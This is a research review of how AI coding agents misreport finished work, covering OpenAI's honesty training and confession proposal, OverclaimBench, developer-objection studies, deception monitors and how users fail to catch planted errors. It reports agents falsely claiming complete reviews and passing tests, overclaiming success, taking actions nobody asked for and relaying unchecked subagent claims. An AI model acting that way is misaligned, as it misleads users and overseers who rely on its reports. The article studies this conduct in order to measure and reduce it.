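OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks needed a network connection or hardware that wasn't there, or were too large to finish. In other tasks, a web-browsing tool was switched off or returned error codes. In a third group, OpenAI removed something essential from the request, such as the image that a question was about.

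In the coding tests, o3 gave deceptive responses 47% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning version 17%. The rate fell from 61% to 11% when browsing tools were broken, and from 87% to 9% when images were missing. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over the reasoning behind a sample of responses representative of real use, and it flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The two models differ in many ways, so the honesty training may not account for the whole improvement, but the tests closely match the tasks OpenAI used in that training.

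The training relies on OpenAI knowing in advance that the task is impossible, and on the agent being able to find out. A broken tool returns an error, and the agent can see that an image is missing. The agent that misreads the pagination request gets no such signal. Its report wouldn't count as deceptive under OpenAI's definition, which covers responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions.

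The tests closest to the pagination request come from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or unanswerable. GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. Although this measure differs from the other three, the gain is much smaller than on those, as one would expect if the training mostly taught the model to admit obstacles it can see.

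Developers could extend the method to loose requests by writing tasks with two plausible readings, recording which one the requester wants, and rewarding the agent for asking or for stating its reading. The Qwen Team's work suggests that developers may currently remove unclear tasks instead. The team built an automated judge that checks whether a coding task's instructions are clear and match its tests, and used it to filter the training data. The filtering made the rewards more reliable and improved results on two of three public benchmarks, but it also removed requests of a few words with no context, the kind many people send to agents.

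Rewarding agents for asking questions would create its own problem, since an agent could collect the reward by asking about everything. OpenAI already tests for similar behaviour, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, from March 2026, lists unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviours the company found in an earlier model.

Smyth and colleagues found that models released in 2026 still gave misleading accounts of most of the reviews they left incomplete. They also note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the model also goes beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions nobody asked for, though OpenAI says the rates are low.

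### Asking for a separate confession

In another proposal, OpenAI leaves the completion report alone and asks the model for a second message about its conduct, which the company calls a confession (OpenAI alignment blog, quoted in Willison, 2026). The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and a model that admits to misbehaviour keeps whatever reward it earned on the task. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where a person can report their own offence, collect the reward and keep the proceeds.

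Suppose an agent skips an archived list but reports that it updated every list. It may lose part of the task reward if it admits the gap in its completion report, but admitting it in a confession earns the reward for honesty without losing any task reward. The proposal therefore removes a reason to overstate, and OpenAI hypothesises that it will teach models to be as honest as possible.

One objection in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong discussion, is that a confession of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the work itself. The objector accepts that confessions can get models to admit things a human would have missed, as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements they can get away with. The objector expects this advantage to disappear as models get better at such predictions.

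The difficulty arises for wrong-goal work even if the model is perfectly honest. The agent on the orders page would confess that it added infinite scroll, ran six tests and knows of no problem. A grader who checked this against the trajectory would find it accurate and reward it. The confession could still help the developer if it had to list the choices the agent made between possible readings of the task. That only works if the agent records its reading as a choice, which it can't do if it never considered page buttons.

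### Telling the explanations apart

False reports could have at least three causes. The agent may have learned to please a grader who couldn't check its work. It may write confident endings out of habit, because nothing in its training tested them. Or it may lack the information that would show the report to be wrong. More than one of these causes may apply to the same model, but they lead to different predictions.

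| Experiment | Learned to please the grader | Untested habit | Lack of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count false reports at successive stages of training | They rise when the grader can't check the work | They stay about level | They fall only as the agent gets better at finding things out |
| Reward accurate reports, with a grader who can check them | They fall | They fall | Little change |
| Tell the agent the missing fact before it writes its report | Little change | Little change | They fall |

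Deception fell from o3 to GPT-5, which suggests that rewards affect how models report visible obstacles. This fits either of the first two explanations. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to compare the same model at several stages of training, as OpenAI did with o3's reasoning, and vary what the grader can see. Lack of information explains the pagination report better than it explains the unfinished reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, where the agent's own record contradicted its report.

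When an agent misreads a request, the person who made it is the only grader sure to have the missing information. The Qwen Team calls users the most faithful verifiers and reports a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark after training on their feedback. Users who click through the orders page will notice the missing buttons and complain, and training on those complaints could penalise the misreading. But Chandna and colleagues say that incentives to mislead people have already appeared in deployed systems through user feedback. A user who can't see the error, such as a manager with a plausible but wrong stock order, will approve the work, and training on that approval will reinforce the error.

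## How often completion reports misstate the work

Published rates of misleading reports by agents range from about 2% to about 80%. Most of the variation comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide by. Some search real sessions for moments when a developer objected. Others give an agent a task, record its tool calls and compare the record with its final message.

### Objections in real coding sessions

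Tang and colleagues searched for objections in 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code and history. Most, 14,789, came from SpecStory, a tool that saves coding chats as text files, which some developers publish on GitHub with their code. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions by developers who agreed to public logging. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and the rest on the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks.

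GPT-5.4 read each full session and listed the episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained, with quotations as evidence. It then checked whether the quotations supported each entry, and kept 16,118 of 29,896. In many of the discarded entries, GPT-5.4 had claimed that the agent skipped a step, but the agent could have done that step outside the log. In others, it had criticised behaviour that the developer never objected to. Two expert annotators reviewed 200 of the episodes it kept and judged 93% of them genuine. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the procedure on 500 sessions and found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, with a similar mix of problems.

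GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode. On a sample of 100, it matched the annotators' agreed labels 84% of the time.

| What went wrong | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread developer intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
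| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the fault | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed commands or tool calls | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes have more than one label.

When agents misreport their work, they mostly do it by claiming success too early. In one session, a developer asked the agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column to hold it. In 27.56% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

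The 22.58% is a share of the episodes in which something went wrong and the developer objected, not of all completion reports. It comes to about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, and Tang and colleagues don't say how many accurate reports the same sessions contained. Self-reporting makes up a larger share of episodes on the command line than in an editor, but episodes of any kind are less frequent there, at 0.051 per user message against 0.132. Multiplying share by frequency gives roughly 1.4 self-reporting episodes per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in an editor.

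From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell while the share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. False reports could therefore have become rarer, but more slowly than other errors. The share rose within both editor sessions and command-line sessions, but neither increase was statistically significant. Command-line sessions became more common in the later months, which probably explains some of the overall rise. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and the appearance of completion, while honest reporting is harder to measure.

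In 90.50% of episodes, the developer wasted effort and lost trust, but there was no damage to the code or other systems. The annotators and GPT-5.4 agreed less about severity (64%) than about anything else. Only 9.33% of episodes ended with a visible fix. Of those, the agent made the fix after the developer objected in 91.49%, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

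Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer pushed back, so an agent that found and repaired an error before anyone complained would usually not appear in the data. This makes it almost inevitable that agents will seem to hardly ever catch their own mistakes, whether or not that is true.

The counts also leave out errors that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. If an agent misread which orders a monthly sales total should include, the page would show a plausible number and the developer might thank the agent and end the session. Tang and colleagues expect their counts to be more complete for violated instructions and overreach, which tend to provoke complaints, than for small coding errors that developers fix themselves. Their data also underrepresent private projects and work inside companies, because they come from people willing to publish their sessions.

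### False claims of a complete review

Smyth and colleagues used a benchmark, OverclaimBench, rather than relying on complaints. It has five review tasks, each of which asks for a one-page brief. The agent has to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review the settings of a cloud infrastructure (100 files), decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files), vet 240 mathematical proofs, or plan a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 documents. Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each collection. In the infrastructure task, for example, a fraud alarm is configured to trigger a response, but the response is switched off.

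The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' command-line tools and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. The files for every task fit into each commercial model's context, so lack of space doesn't explain why those agents skipped files. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so a report that didn't mention a gap left out information the prompt had requested.

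As in the test already described, a file counted as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the report of every incomplete run, using a list of the files the agent had and hadn't read.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from every file | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
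| Skipped files and didn't disclose it | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those incomplete runs (80.4%, or 54.6% of all runs), the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the skipped files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

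The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Grok 4.6 claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in 54 it neither claimed one nor mentioned the gap. Every Opus 5 report on an incomplete run either disclosed the gap (25 runs) or claimed a complete review (36 runs).

Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. GPT-5.6 Terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't require reading it. Opus 5 gave a much better account in one of its proof reviews. It reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it called 113 unread proofs in one folder the main gap in its findings.

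OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task, yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of the reviews they left incomplete. One possible reason is that nothing stopped these agents from finishing, so they would have had to admit to taking a shortcut rather than report an obstacle.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read from every file. The unread material explains most of the difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where the defects were especially hard to spot. Their users at least knew about the gap. A user who reads that all 221 files of a payments service have passed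 inspection has much less reason to look again.

The 80.4% figure is, if anything, generous to the agents, because a file counted as read if the agent had read one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. In one run that covered every file, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their text, and the benchmark does not count that report as misleading.

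An agent can read a faulty line and still approve it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, the model approved it in some runs. In those runs, it had restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given. A log of tool calls can't expose this kind of false claim, because the model did receive the whole file.

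### Delegating the reading

Agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other agents that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running six of the models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, another 1,200 times. The prompt required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

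| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegating to subagents reduced a user's chance of receiving a misleading report from 46.0% to 30.5%, because more reviews were complete. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, and the misleading share of incomplete reviews did rise. But users receive every review and can't tell which ones are incomplete, so their risk depends on the overall rate. The two sets of incomplete reviews also aren't quite comparable, because Opus 5 left 28 reviews incomplete on its own and only 6 with subagents, and those 6 may have been unusual.

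An agent that delegates work may also pass on a subagent's claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. They used only five tasks, and they made the collections large and scattered the evidence partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test.

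The verdicts depend on one model's reading of the reports. When that model judged each incomplete run eight times, it reached the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements between its verdicts were over whether a report made a false claim or silently omitted something, and both count as misleading. The model's verdicts are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong.

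### How much of the work a closing message covers

Most omissions in a completion report are harmless, because a user doesn't want to hear about every file the agent opened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much ordinary reports leave out. They used 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat. That collection also supplied over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions, so the two studies overlap. They treated the agent's final message as its report, had a language model split it into claims, and matched each claim to at most one action in the log.

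On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so the figure could hardly have been high. It also exaggerates how much the reports left out, because the log covers the whole session, which often includes several requests, while the final message may describe only the last one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then asked a model to list the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands, from the report alone. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are right with the share of real actions that are listed. Suppose an agent read six files, edited two and ran two commands, but the model infers only one edit and one command from its report. Both listed actions are right, but the agent took ten, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33. The study's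 average was 0.20, so a reader with only the closing message would learn little about how the agent had worked.

Omissions from a report were only a weak sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where that happened, reports omitted about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions, after adjusting for session and report length.

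Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the reports with the plans that agents had stated earlier. Agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps on average. The further a session departed from its plan, the more the order of actions in the report resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. This suggests that an agent may describe what it meant to do, although part of the correlation follows from the arithmetic. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than the log. Only sessions that departed from their plans could therefore have shown the effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that their result does not establish intent or whether the reports were right about outcomes.

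The study's figure for false claims is its least reliable. A language model judged that 35.3% of the claims had no support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and agreed with the model on only 56% of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement). The model judged claims in the agent's favor far more often than they did, and they draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

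The claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand are still useful as examples. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its commands had only searched the text of the test files and had never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but according to its log it had inspected an automated test run and read files, and had run no command that would create one. They note that the agent may well have believed its report was true. About a third of all the claims in the reports were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug. These are harder to match to a particular action than a claim to have edited a file.

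### What companies measure

Companies can observe far more sessions than outside researchers can, but they seldom classify them by whether the agent's report is true. Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system at Meta that detects when a coding agent is going astray and sends it a correction. They chose which problems to look for by studying sessions that Meta's developers had marked with "Dislike". They then used language models to search for those problems in 42,807 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use, and found at least one in 29.2% of them.

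The most common problem, "Did Not Follow Instructions", appeared in 15.95% of trajectories. The rate was 18.69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.19% for the later Opus 4.5. This category would include misread goals, but it also covers ignored constraints, solutions only loosely related to the request, and excessive explanation. Because the search doesn't depend on a complaint, it can find errors that the developer let pass, but only if the conversation shows what the developer wanted. Nanda and colleagues required their classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so up to a fifth of the flags could be wrong.

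Their taxonomy has no category for false completion reports. An agent that misread a request would be counted once, for the misreading, whether it announced success or admitted its doubts.

AI developers look at completion claims before they release models. Smyth and colleagues report, without giving a rate, that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 scores "false completion claims", as does the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

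The lowest figure here comes from OpenAI, whose monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive. It covered a sample of ordinary use, in which many responses involve no long task to misreport. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent, the newer GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so they don't give a rate of false completion claims. OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which could account for some of the drop.

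### The rates side by side

| Source | What it tests | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Claims about the agent's own work, where a developer objected | 16,118 episodes of misalignment | 22.58% inaccurate self-reporting |
| Tang and colleagues | Goal claim, indirectly, through developers' objections | 16,118 episodes of misalignment | 26.95% misread intent |
| Smyth and colleagues | Action claim: which files the agent read | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% misleading |
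| Smyth and colleagues | Action claim: which files the agent read | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% misleading |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Coverage of the log, whether or not the claims are true | Actions per session, in 5,115 sessions | 9.4% mentioned, on average |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Action and check claims, with an unreliable judge | Claims in closing messages | 35.3% unsupported |
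| Nanda and colleagues | The work itself, without the report | 42,807 trajectories | 15.95% did not follow instructions |
| OpenAI, on GPT-5 | Misstatements of the model's actions or reasoning | Sample of responses from ordinary use | 2.1% flagged |
| OpenAI, on GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned behaviour in general | More than 54,000 simulated tasks | About half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |

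None of these figures isolates confident reports of success on a misread goal. OverclaimBench doesn't test the goal claim, and Advani's rates of false success on the benchmarks tau2-bench and AppWorld can include both misread goals and execution failures.

Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring the rate, because an episode in their data can have both the misread-intent label and the self-reporting label. But counting the episodes with both labels would miss the pagination episode, which has only the first. To get the rate from their data, someone would have to reread the roughly 4,340 misread-intent episodes and record what the agent claimed when it finished. Even then, the rate would cover only the misreadings that a developer noticed.

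## What users do when they receive a plausible wrong result

### Errors planted in an agent's code

Tang and colleagues could count a misread request only if the developer objected to it. Researchers can measure how often people accept wrong work only if they know beforehand that it is wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a study of 36 people, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent.

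Each task called for one function, for example to handle a waiting list or a member's bill, in software that manages classes and their members. Participants had a written brief with all the requirements, a code editor, a panel for running their own examples, and an agent that edited the file directly. They had to use the agent, and they could submit a function only after it passed "pre-merge checks", automatic tests that they could run but not read. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

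The agent's code was correct, had a silent defect, or had a visible defect. A silent defect broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. A visible defect failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, with one task of each kind per round, in an order that varied from person to person. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

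Of the 71 tasks that had a silent defect and produced a usable result, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues give no rate for the visible defects but say participants readily identified them. Those defects were hard to miss because a comment pointed to the fault and a function that failed the checks could not go forward. They were also cruder, and in five of the six tasks they made the function return nothing or only empty values. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of an obvious bug, but it measures what people do with work that looks right.

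| What the function had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge class times that overlap in the same room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class, without duplicates | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status from a log | Used the first reading in the log, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
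| Put members in a queue, one place each | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Treated capitals as different again in the final sort | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges, less refunds | Ignored the refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The 39% is an average over six bugs of very different difficulty, so a different six could easily have given 20% or 60%. Python beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

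### Reviews that test nothing relevant

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did some review beyond running the pre-merge checks. The failures came at different points after that.

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the pre-merge checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
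| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. A generic check might be rerunning the example from the brief or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what might be wrong with it.

In the billing task, the function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The faulty version left out refunds as well. The supplied example might not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge might not either. But if a member has paid $50 and received a $50 refund, the total should be zero, and the faulty code gives $50. To catch the fault this way, a participant has to think of testing a refund and know what the total should be. In the five misread cases across the six tasks, a participant had output on the screen that showed a fault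 but did not see what it meant.

Some participants had the agent do the review as well. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, and another copied in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases. This can catch slips, but the tests may share the code's mistake, as they did on the orders page. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that users then have to judge whether the tests match what they intended, which in the researchers' view moves the effort of reviewing without reducing it. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, then trying a mixed-case input, which failed.

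Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they reviewed the work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as opening the brief or running an example. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. A log of clicks and messages records only behavioural oversight and can mislead. In tasks where participants fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which looks like idleness in a log.

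### Confidence after a missed error

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the function met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived (79%). Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested also gave nearly the same confidence estimates whether they succeeded or failed.

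Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for defects they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people call themselves thorough whatever they do. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

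Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round. After seeing which of their solutions had failed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Dissanayake and colleagues note that practice may explain part of the improvement. Ordinary users also aren't told which of the agent's earlier solutions failed.

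### Why people stop checking

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, most of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without looking closely. The interviewees said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One described examining the work at first and then easing off: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

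Each success a user sees makes the next check seem less worthwhile. The user then checks less and sees fewer of the remaining errors, which makes the agent's record look even better. Researchers who study automation call this complacency, and they described it in people monitoring machines long before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a related problem in 1983. Automating routine work leaves people to supervise it but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. One interviewee complained of getting rusty at coding for this reason.

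A visible failure can get users to start checking again. One interviewee did so after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. In the experiment, this effect may have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Across all silent defects that followed a visible one in the same round, participants did no better than on those that came before it.

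Agents also give users fewer chances to notice an error. One interviewee recalled that users of earlier chatbots copied code back and forth, so they at least saw it. A coding agent runs and repairs its own code, so a user can write one prompt, do something else, and come back to a finished feature. Several interviewees then checked only whether it worked. The interviewee who compared agents with chatbots also said that even a long exchange can be mindless if the user only writes "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

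Some interviewees did this knowingly and considered it a fair trade. Others noticed only afterwards, when something broke. Dissanayake and colleagues relate this to the psychologist Ellen Langer's account of mindlessness, in which people follow familiar cues and overlook a difference that matters in the current situation. In the experiment, a passing check was such a cue. One participant ran the checks and a few tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The instructions had warned participants not to assume this.

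### How often developers object

Developers working on their own projects often push back on an agent's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of logged sessions that Tang and colleagues, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, also used. By September 2026 it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 user prompts. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After roughly 46% of prompts, they pushed back on what it had done by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Interruptions and pushback together come to 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns.

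In one session, a developer asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word. In another session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the developer replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

The 46% is a broad count that includes developers who changed their own minds ("actually, let's do X instead"). A small language model labelled the prompts, and its labels for whether a prompt was pushback matched human judges' labels in only 79 of 100 cases. Tang and colleagues required quoted evidence that the agent had gone wrong and found 0.051 episodes per user message on the command line, about a ninth of the 46% rate. The rate of justified complaints probably lies between the two.

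Neither rate includes the errors that developers never noticed.

Users also judge agents' work by deciding what to keep. Of the lines of code that agents produced, 59.4% ended up in a commit, a saved version of the project. People deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. The share was 44.3% in the first release of the data in April 2026, but the mix of projects and agents changed in between, so better agents may not account for all of the increase. The dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, which probably makes the agents look better than they are.

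The share was higher, at 65.0%, in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues say that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Their security scan suggests that less scrutiny is at least part of the reason. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 flagged vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together. But the projects may differ, and a third of all the flags came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside tools. Vibe coding sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February to more than 50% in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with research cited in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which suggests that experienced developers rarely work this way because they consider code generated in one go unreliable. The difference may be due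 to who opts into public logging.

Some agents can present a plan before they change any files. Calls to leave this planning stage made up 0.1% of all tool calls in these logs, but they were the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. A plan is often the first place where a developer can read how the agent has understood the request, and a misreading is easy to correct at that point. If the agent on the orders page had written "load more orders on scroll" in a plan, the developer could have stopped it with one sentence.

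### Errors that draw no reaction

Most AI users are not developers with logging tools, and they may complain much less. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It flagged problems in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one of the most common types of failure, which they call the silent mismatch, the response serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither side remarks on it.

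The 79% figure probably overstates the share of errors that users fail to notice. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, and someone who sees a useless answer and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who believes it. When Potts and Sudhof excluded these conversations, the invisible share dropped to 50%. They also report that when current models answered 2,000 of the old single-message prompts, failures were much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible. No user saw the new answers, so no user could have objected to them.

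Experience seems to make errors more visible. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same distinction, reports that 85.6% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% for highly fluent users. The fluent users had more failures overall, which the paper links to their habit of pushing back and refining. Some of the gap may follow from how fluency is defined, if the definition includes pushing back.

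### Work that looks finished

Agents usually deliver a finished object, such as a web page or a spreadsheet, and people may question it less than they would an argument. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared conversations on its Claude website that produced an "artifact" (code, a document, an interactive tool or something similar) with conversations that did not. It covered 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, and a language model recorded which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each.

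| What users did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated on the result | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

These users put more effort into saying what they wanted, which should make misreadings rarer, and slightly less into checking the result. Anthropic offers three explanations without choosing between them. Polished work may seem not to need questioning. Facts may matter less in the tasks involved, such as designing a screen. Or users may test the artifact outside the conversation, for example by running the code. The last explanation seems likely for software, and it would mean that users still do some of the checking where the conversation doesn't show it.

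Surveys can measure checking that logs don't capture, if people answer honestly. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted from November 2024 to January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the study, which the researchers say they conducted independently. Two in three employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) gives the first figure as 66% and the number of workers surveyed as 32,352.

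The 66% includes everyone who has ever done this, so it doesn't measure how often people do it. An employee who once pasted an AI-written lunch invitation into an email counts the same as one who never reads anything before sending it. The survey also predates most of the agents in this field, and respondents mainly used general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Of the same workers, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, and 55% had passed off its output as their own. This may matter more than the previous finding when errors reach other people, because a colleague who receives such work has no reason to look for the kind of mistake an agent makes and may assume that someone has already read it.

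### When it is reasonable not to check

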